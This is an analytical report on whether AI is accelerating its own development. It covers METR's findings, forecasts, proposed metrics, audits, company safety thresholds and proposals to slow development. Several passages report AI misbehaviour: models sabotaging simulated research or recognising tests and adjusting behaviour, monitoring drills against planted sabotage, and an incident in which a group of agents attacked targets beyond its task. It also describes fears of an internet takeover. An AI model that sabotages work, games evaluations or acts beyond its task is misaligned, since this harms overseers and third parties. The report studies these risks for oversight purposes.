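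Moving chips from one use to another can also speed up research temporarily. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share is now above 1%, it cannot grow a hundredfold again. Some of the recent speed-up may have come from laboratories using their chips for AI labour for the first time. Further gains would then have to come from better models or more chips.

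### Forecasts and how they have fared

The day after METR published its finding, Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That forecast depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds, and how quickly. Suppose research starts at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after each step of progress that would once have taken a year. The first three steps take six months, three months and six weeks, and all the later ones fit within a year of the start. If each doubling instead requires progress that would once have taken two years, all the steps together take two years. If the pace stays at twice the old one, two years bring only four years' worth of progress.

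For the pace to keep doubling, AI has to speed researchers up more and more. Cotra considers this a reasonable default expectation as models improve. But on Cotra's account, this uplift must keep growing just to hold the present pace, so its growth alone would not show that progress is compounding.

Cotra has a good record on shorter-term questions. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra placed third among more than 400 participants in a survey that asked for forecasts about AI in 2025. But Cotra also titled a 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Neither result is much evidence of how well Cotra can predict a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed.

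Other recent forecasts have also tended to be too cautious. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, while METR's estimates for Anthropic imply about 1.8. In August 2025, a panel of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. Those forecasts can't be settled yet, but they look low now that the pace of progress at one company has roughly doubled within about a year. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development. These comparisons all depend on METR being right about the size and cause of the speed-up, and they concern how soon AI would help rather than whether its help would compound.

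Several forecasts are about how far AI research could be automated in the next two years. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its successor without people. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and suggest that AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Benjamin Todd considers near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027.

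Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the share kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in November 2027. But people presumably hand over the easiest work first, and AI's poor results on open-ended research suggest that the last part will be much harder to automate. Todd's date for full automation therefore seems too early as a central estimate, though the recent increase is a reason not to dismiss it. Even if the date is right, progress could fade after full automation if r is below 1.

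Before the 2026 results, AI researchers were already divided on whether the speed-up would feed on itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But in 16 of the interviews, participants were sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

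Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Participants suggested that company researchers were more confident because they had watched earlier objections fail, but also because their employers have investors to impress. They attributed academics' doubts to decades of broken promises about AI, and to some academics' worry that talk of an intelligence explosion would damage their reputation or funding. The sample can't show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations.

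The interviews are more useful for showing what would have changed participants' minds. One participant suggested watching for AI that made researchers ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff now informally report more than that. Another mentioned a 40-hour time horizon, then perhaps five doublings away, and the best public models have since reached 27 hours. Participants also named autonomous model training and the discovery of new algorithms. AI has partly met several of these conditions in little more than a year, which favours those who expected a clear path to automation, but meeting them doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating.

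### What the next year could show

The most informative observation would be whether Anthropic's models improve faster in 2027 than in 2026 without faster growth in training or experiment compute. Scores on the company's index have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025. If the speed-up was a one-off step, the pace will stay the same and scores will rise by about 29 points over the next year. If the pace doubles again smoothly over that year, the gain will be about 42 points, and if it falls back by half, about 21.

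Six months will probably be too short to tell whether the speed-up is compounding. If the pace were on its way to doubling, the gain by then would be only three points larger than at a constant pace, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. After a year the gap would be 13 points, which could be detected using scores from several models. If the supply of chips stayed on its current trend, a gain of around 40 points over that year would be strong evidence of compounding, though the acceleration could still end later. With many more chips, the same gain would be much weaker evidence of AI's contribution.

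Direct measurements of software efficiency would help even more, because efficiency is the main uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. A laboratory could repeatedly measure how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of ability and check whether that amount halves faster over time. This would quickly distinguish an r of 2 from an r of 0.7. But if r is 1.07, efficiency would grow about 6.8-fold in the first year of full automation, compared with 6.3-fold at a constant pace, and no current measure is precise enough to detect the difference.

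## What to measure and who should see it

A few companies hold much of the evidence that could show whether AI is speeding up its own development, and they choose what to record and publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes fourteen metrics to supply missing evidence. Some track how much of the research AI does and how fast models improve. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. AI could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by taking over routine tasks and helping with the review.

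### Tests and surveys

Five of the metrics come from experiments. The simplest is a model's score on research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper or choosing which idea to test. Companies already publish such scores, but mostly for software engineering. A more expensive version compares AI alone, people alone and the two together. If the mixed team does best, people still contribute something. If they mainly checked the AI's output, rather than working in parallel on separate tasks, the result also suggests that human review still improves the work.

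Both kinds of test could also show whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities research. If AI improved faster at capabilities research than at safety research, safety could fall behind even with AI helping both. Few suitable tests of safety research exist yet. A company could get a rougher answer sooner by asking its safety and pretraining teams how much AI speeds them up, and by reporting how many people work on each team. But a safety team that feels twice as productive may not be making models twice as safe, especially if models are getting better at hiding bad behaviour.

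Compute efficiency measures progress more directly. It tracks how much less computing power a company needs each year to reach a fixed score. It can mislead, though, because some improvements raise efficiency more in larger runs. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10^15 calculations, but 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. A company that only made its runs larger could therefore appear to have found better methods.

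The other two experiments concern control. Misalignment tests put a model in a simulated research job and record how often it cheats or sabotages the work. Models increasingly recognise such tests and adjust their behaviour, so the results may be too reassuring. In oversight drills, staff instruct a model to sabotage an experiment or plant a security hole, then count how often the company's monitoring catches it. The drills measure how well the monitoring works, but not how often a model would do this unprompted.

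Chan and colleagues also propose two surveys. In one, staff would estimate how much AI speeds up each kind of task. These estimates have the weaknesses of all self-reports, and they can also miss real gains, since people may stop counting a task as part of their job once AI does it. The other survey would cover major decisions, such as starting a large training run, dividing chips between teams or releasing a model. The people who approve each decision would record whether AI had suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they largely adopted. This would show how far AI has moved from carrying out research to directing it, though staff might play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

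### What companies could record

Software could record what researchers do at their computers each day and sort it into categories such as designing experiments, writing code, instructing AI and checking its output. A shift towards instructing and checking would be strong evidence of automation. The records would also show how much time researchers now spend coding, which Kwa had to guess when estimating researchers' uplift from AI. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff might object to the surveillance.

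A company could also check samples of AI-written code and analysis for defects, recording who reviewed each sample and when each defect was found. The number of defects found depends on how thoroughly people check. Suppose the code contains 50 defects in a month and reviewers catch 80% of them, so they record 40. If the next month they have too much code to review properly and catch only 30% of another 50, they record 15, and the code seems to have improved. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report defects separately for each level of review, and to include those found after the code is in use.

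The third record would cover incidents in which AI worked against its users, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation. Each entry would describe the task, how the company caught the behaviour, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The count would miss behaviour that a model successfully hid, but the oversight drills could help correct for this by measuring how much planted sabotage the monitoring catches. Six detected incidents would suggest about ten in all if the monitoring catches 60%, but thirty if it catches 20%. Even the corrected figure would be rough, because a model acting on its own initiative may be harder to catch than one following a tester's orders.

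The last four metrics describe the organisation:

- **Headcount.** A fall in the number of researchers would suggest that AI is replacing them. But the number could keep rising until shortly before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.
- **Use of computing power.** If the company's own agents take up a growing amount of computing relative to its customers' use, it is probably automating more research. The comparison helps separate automation from general growth, though changes in customer demand also affect it.
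- **Capital share.** This is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as AI replaces labour, but it also rises when training runs grow or chips become dearer. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by a third, the share becomes 80% although AI does no more of the work.
- **Permissions.** A list of what AI may do without approval, such as changing live code or starting a training run, would show how much the company trusts it. In practice staff may grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

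Most of these metrics would show automation only after it had happened, and they could miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might do nearly every task while progress still depends on people to set the direction of research. Automating that last task could speed up research enormously but barely change the metrics.

### Why experts read the same evidence differently

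Better data may not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues report that participants in a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) kept talking past one another because they had different models of how automation proceeds. In one model, AI does a growing share of the research and each gain speeds up the next. In another, AI's share also grows, but its improvements are too small to sustain the process and capabilities level off. In a third, a few tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else. In a fourth, research continually creates new kinds of work for people.

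All four are compatible with AI writing more code and completing longer tasks for a while. People can also explain away evidence that seems to contradict their view. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. Similarly, if AI quickly automates some tasks, that might help to automate the rest, or those tasks might have been unusually easy to define and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to rule out or to detect in advance.

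Records of researchers' time could still distinguish some of these models. If a few tasks hold everything back, researchers' hours should shift to those tasks and stay there. If research keeps creating new work, new categories of task should appear. If AI is taking over the whole process, people should spend less time on every part of it, including choosing what to study. Whether progress will compound or level off depends on how quickly methods improve, which time records don't measure, so companies would also have to track compute efficiency.

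The workshop's list of indicators covers broad abilities, scores on research tasks and signs from inside companies. Participants thought three were especially valuable and could be collected immediately: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of research progress such as effective compute, and researchers' impressions. They also thought companies could easily disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones.

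The workshop proposed a ladder of research tasks that rises from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and finally to setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, though Epoch AI has since tested whether models can invent a training method. Because AI might reach the top only shortly before full automation, leaving little time to respond, Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly it climbs the lower rungs.

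The primer that AISI published on 30 November gives governments a reason to track who does AI research as well as how fast it goes. The more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. According to the primer, AI already proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects. A capability index cannot show whether such projects are becoming common, or whether people still set the priorities and judge the results.

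### Testing whether people understand the work

None of these metrics has a threshold at which anyone must act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes this criticism of Chan and colleagues' proposals and of the figures Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their use of agents. A company could watch human review decline for a year without reaching a point at which it had promised to stop. Some companies have set thresholds for how much AI accelerates progress, but those do not test whether staff understand what their AI systems are building.

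Staff can approve work without understanding it. When Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task, it means Claude does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

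In a comprehension audit, independent auditors with long-term access to a company would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training method. They would study it in advance, then call in the people responsible at short notice so that nobody had time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the staff would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. Each important part would need at least one person in the group who understood it. The staff would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field itself understands this only to a limited extent.

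After a failed audit, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the staff had filled the gap in their knowledge. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything and require the company to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not face discipline, which should give them less reason to bluff.

If auditors choose work at random and a share f of it would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is

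1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%. Random audits could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but they would often miss a rare, dangerous lapse. To find rare lapses, auditors would also target work that showed signs of little human review.

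Audits give a company a clear rule for stopping, but auditors still have to judge how much understanding is enough. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature and need testing in practice. Few people have both the expertise and the independence to audit, and an auditor who relies on the company for income or future access may hesitate to fail it. Staff could understand a piece of work well and still be wrong about whether it is safe.

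Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to see whether human review is already declining. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026, covering between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use in both periods. For changes from 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers, often with automated tools, the share reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout the period.

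Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line, with the rate falling to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes. This suggests that each line gets less attention, though AI's wordier code may also need fewer comments per line. Contributors submit about 2.8 times as much code, so 46% as many comments per line would still mean about 1.3 times as many comments per contributor. The figures are therefore better evidence that review has failed to keep up with the code than that people have stopped reviewing. The decline may be larger or smaller at AI companies than in open-source projects.

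### Who gets to see the evidence

Even good metrics are of little use to outsiders who cannot see or check them. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, sets conditions for their independence and access. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it does not require a company to let evaluators examine its development process or code, or question its developers. Anthropic gave METR much more than AEF-1 requires. METR controlled its own conclusions and could disclose that there were redactions, but Anthropic chose what to redact.

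These terms keep a company from changing the evaluator's conclusions or hiding that evidence is missing. But the company still decides what the evaluator and the public see, and whether to invite the evaluator back. An independent referee who read both the full and redacted versions could check whether each redaction protected a research method or only spared the company embarrassment, without publishing the redacted material.

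Anthropic and a committee of the British Parliament are arguing over what METR's public report left out. On 27 November the committee's chair, the MP Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White repeated the company's argument that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help rivals, but accepted that leaving it out made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity was a reason to keep the report from the public but not from a committee.

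Byrne's distinction is sound. If the details would help rivals, publishing them could speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow, but that harm depends on rivals seeing them. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or doubt that a committee has the technical staff to interpret the data. Sharing the full report with AISI, which already works with the company on model safety, might address both concerns. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel companies to share even their models and depends on the companies' goodwill.

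Toner and colleagues suggest that companies give detailed information privately to the government and more general reports to the public. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already works with them. If that failed, the government could use existing powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act, to require disclosure. When the workshop report came out in January, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's new transparency law revealed little about how far companies had automated their research.

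Companies are often least willing to share the figures that governments need most. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark scores and staff surveys as mostly low in sensitivity, but they rate data on how companies divide computing power and on AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect the latter two in confidence, along with data on capital shares and incidents of subversion, possibly as industry-wide totals.

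Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a change at a single company. Suppose four equally large companies each use a tenth of their chips to run research agents. If one of them doubles its share, the industry's share rises only from 10% to 12.5%. A government would therefore learn more from separate figures for each company, and could decide afterwards which totals were safe to publish. With so few companies, each could subtract its own figures from a published total and learn something about its rivals.

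Compulsory disclosure also has drawbacks. Workshop participants with government experience said companies had been willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could lead companies to let their lawyers decide what to share, and could write into law a list of indicators that soon goes out of date. The dispute over METR's report shows the limits of relying on goodwill, since a company can refuse when the information matters most. But no law required Anthropic to give METR access, so a badly designed duty might get governments less information than companies now volunteer. A short list of compulsory figures that regulators could update would reduce this risk while leaving room for informal sharing.

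Employees could reveal what formal reports omit. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous acceleration of research may not break any law. Toner and colleagues therefore favour protections written for staff at frontier AI companies, like those in California's law.

Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He thinks legislators should ask for everything the company knows about the acceleration, as well as METR's full report. A subpoena would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, but it could only produce records that exist, and a company may never have tracked how its researchers spend their time or how often its monitoring misses sabotage.

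## Company thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

AI companies have promised in voluntary safety policies to take extra precautions if their models start to speed up AI research. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's reason is that faster research could quickly bring on every other danger from AI, such as help with biological weapons.

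### Anthropic's threshold

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out two ways the company can reach its threshold for automated research. One is for its models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other, which is disputed, is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

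Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic only if it observes or expects its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

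Anthropic explains "twice as fast" with an example. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

The threshold has changed twice since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. The February version referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress, which is much harder to double.

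The threshold also depends on the baseline. A baseline of 2018 to 2024 includes little of the speed-up that came with reasoning models. A baseline that uses the fastest sustained pace includes any part of that speed-up that happened without much help from AI, so it can lead to a higher threshold.

In July Anthropic decided that constant or slowing progress would not meet its acceleration threshold, even if that progress were dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because the trend might simply continue. A laboratory could therefore depend on AI for most of its research and never reach the threshold, as long as ideas became harder to find about as quickly as AI sped up the work. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but the test would not detect people losing their understanding of the research, which could happen even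 at a steady pace.

### What Anthropic must do after crossing it

At the threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings
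- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish its progress and findings in its risk reports, with outside review

The logs address a problem that Anthropic described to investors. As Claude does more of the company's work, people may lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand or control.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must then see each part of the report, with redactions only for legal reasons. The reviewers publish their comments, including whether they think the public redactions were justified.

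None of these measures requires Anthropic to slow down. The company separately recommends more demanding precautions for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that its models don't have dangerous goals, and that even its own chief executive could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

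Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model beyond the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, while its own precautions are weaker than theirs. Both situations will be rare while several companies have similar models and reveal little about their safeguards. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but leaves that to its own judgement.

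According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic's earlier policy was to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain that it would be safe. Anthropic dropped this rule in February, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but without the rule, reaching the threshold has much less effect on what Anthropic does.

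### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes two such levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

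The company tests for early signs of these abilities and sets an alert threshold below each critical level so it has time to prepare. Google DeepMind (2025) says that once a model reaches a critical level for AI research, the company will analyse whether it has made the risks manageable, both before using the model widely internally and before releasing it.

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. The one listed under AI research covers a model's ability to hide what it is doing (stealth) and to recognise its circumstances, such as being in a test (situational awareness). It does not provide an earlier warning of faster research. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance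 on the company's own judgement.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, defines two levels of AI self-improvement capability. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it lets OpenAI produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI must strengthen its security at "High" and halt further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

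OpenAI's rule would require a halt, a much tougher consequence than Anthropic's, but only at a much more distant threshold. Under Greenblatt's formulas, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would take a researcher uplift of about 34, compared with 5.3 for Anthropic's doubling. Anthropic could cross its threshold years before OpenAI crosses its own, or only months before if the speed-up compounds. Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no number, so when the company reported no significant end-to-end acceleration in October, outsiders had no figure to check that conclusion against.

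### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

In early February, Anthropic still had a lower threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but acknowledged that the possibility was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Later that month it replaced its old thresholds with the new policy and published its first risk report under it. In April it said that AI's contribution to its research was still "well short of" a doubling.

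In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, largely because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with few respondents and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, even though its own policy treats that as a danger. METR recommended that Anthropic use indicators that would reveal acceleration earlier.

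Anthropic's August report cited leading indicators that suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions.

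In its review of that report, published on 5 November, METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought the models might already have crossed the threshold, which is compatible with low risk because it described the threshold as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July.

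By then, Anthropic had begun to discuss the threshold in the prospectus for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build.

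Cotra had argued four days earlier that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra relied on METR's findings for October, so the argument is consistent with the view of researchers who leaned the other way about July. Cotra's argument also concerned progress that had already happened, whereas Anthropic's determination depended partly on forecasts. The day before its announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this.

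Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since a company can expect its pace to double even if no current model has crossed the threshold. But METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus did not identify the models or give the size or timing of the expected speed-up. Readers can check a few of the figures behind the 1.97 dispute, but almost none of the evidence behind the determination.

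It is also unclear which obligations the determination triggered. Outside review is compulsory only if a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named a model that did. On a literal reading of the rule, the company could have met its threshold in November without yet being required to get a review. The next risk report, due by about mid-February 2027, should show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

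Another statement in the 2 November filing could matter more than any of the measures in the policy. According to Yang (2026), in *Anthropic May Soon Reach the Threshold for AI Significantly Accelerating R&D*, Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control, which would apply regardless of how fast AI progressed. But Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

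### Measuring a doubling near the line

If estimates of the speed-up always had the same relative uncertainty as METR's figure of 1.9, which has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, an estimate would have to be at least about 2.5 for its whole interval to be above 2, and at most about 1.4 for its whole interval to be below 2. Between those values, whether the speed-up counts as above 2 depends on who has the burden of proof.

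In October 2024, Anthropic began to require a positive case that each model was sufficiently far from its thresholds. It could hardly have made that case for a threshold of 2 with an estimated speed-up of 1.9. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so in August the company was able to say, on the same evidence, that it was still below the threshold.

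METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, while the policy uses the fastest pace the company had sustained without much help from AI. The policy's threshold could therefore be higher than twice METR's baseline.

The baseline could rise in future. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025. If that faster pace had lasted for three generations of models without significant help from AI, it would have become the new baseline, and Anthropic would have had to double its pace again to reach the threshold. Under this wording, the company could postpone the threshold by attributing less of the earlier speed-up to AI, though nothing suggests that it has done so.

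### The incentive to decide late

Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, chooses much of the evidence and controls how much of it the public sees. METR did not always check the threshold. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and considered whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but said it did not try to verify that the company was complying with its policies. Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

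Anthropic's policy sets no penalty for recognising an acceleration months after it began, whereas recognising one early brings stronger precautions and more scrutiny sooner. If the company did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to announce it. At twice the old pace, its models would have improved as much in that time as they previously did in about eight months.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as describing a business that depends on recursive self-improvement and will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. Investors might therefore welcome news that the threshold was near, while regulators might want to intervene. Companies can also face legal claims for leaving important risks out of such filings. That may help explain why Anthropic told investors about the determination in the prospectus, while Zinner found no separate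 announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

The case is partly favourable to Anthropic. METR could say that "roughly two" was more informative than "less than two" only because the company had published a number. A promise to act when AI "substantially" speeds up research would have been much harder to dispute. Anthropic also let METR review its February and August reports, although its policy did not automatically require outside review for models below the threshold. The company also allowed itself to act on expectations, so it could declare the threshold met before benchmark scores confirmed it.

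The weaker consequences may have made that declaration easier. Declaring a similar threshold met under the old rule could have forced Anthropic to stop training, which gave it a strong reason to argue that 1.97 fell short of 2. The company can now admit that it has crossed the threshold and continue training. An outside body with the power to decide could make a strict rule more credible, but Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers only the right to comment.

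## Proposals to slow, limit or regulate automated AI research

In the second half of 2026, company employees, chief executives, members of Congress and the British government proposed limits on AI development that go beyond companies' own safety policies. Some proposals would only create a way to coordinate a slowdown, while others would let a government stop a training run.

### The open letter

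On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who included chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

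The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. So it does not specify a capability that would trigger a slowdown or a body that could order one. The signatories wanted a mechanism in place before AI takes over AI research, after which the pace would no longer depend on how fast people can work. According to Notebookcheck, they also wanted any slowdown to be verifiable.

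AI companies turned to the government because they compete with each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both do better by cooperating but are each tempted to cheat. Two laboratories might both prefer a slow race, but if one slows down, the other can win by speeding up. An agreement is much more likely to hold if each laboratory can check that the other is keeping it.

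The US government could already restrict access to some models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those of the Anthropic models. But restricting access to a finished model does not by itself slow work on the next one.

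### Amodei's plan for a law

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

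He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make their models safer. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study.

The September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

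*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for a law. Michael Parekh describes them in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, because a model can cause harm or be stolen before its release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for dangerous abilities and for signs that people could lose control of them. The government could then block a model's release or stop its training.

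Amodei's November proposals go well beyond what Anthropic proposed in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for regular risk reports and independent evaluation, and would have let federal law override state laws on the specific safety functions it covered. In November, Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the law.

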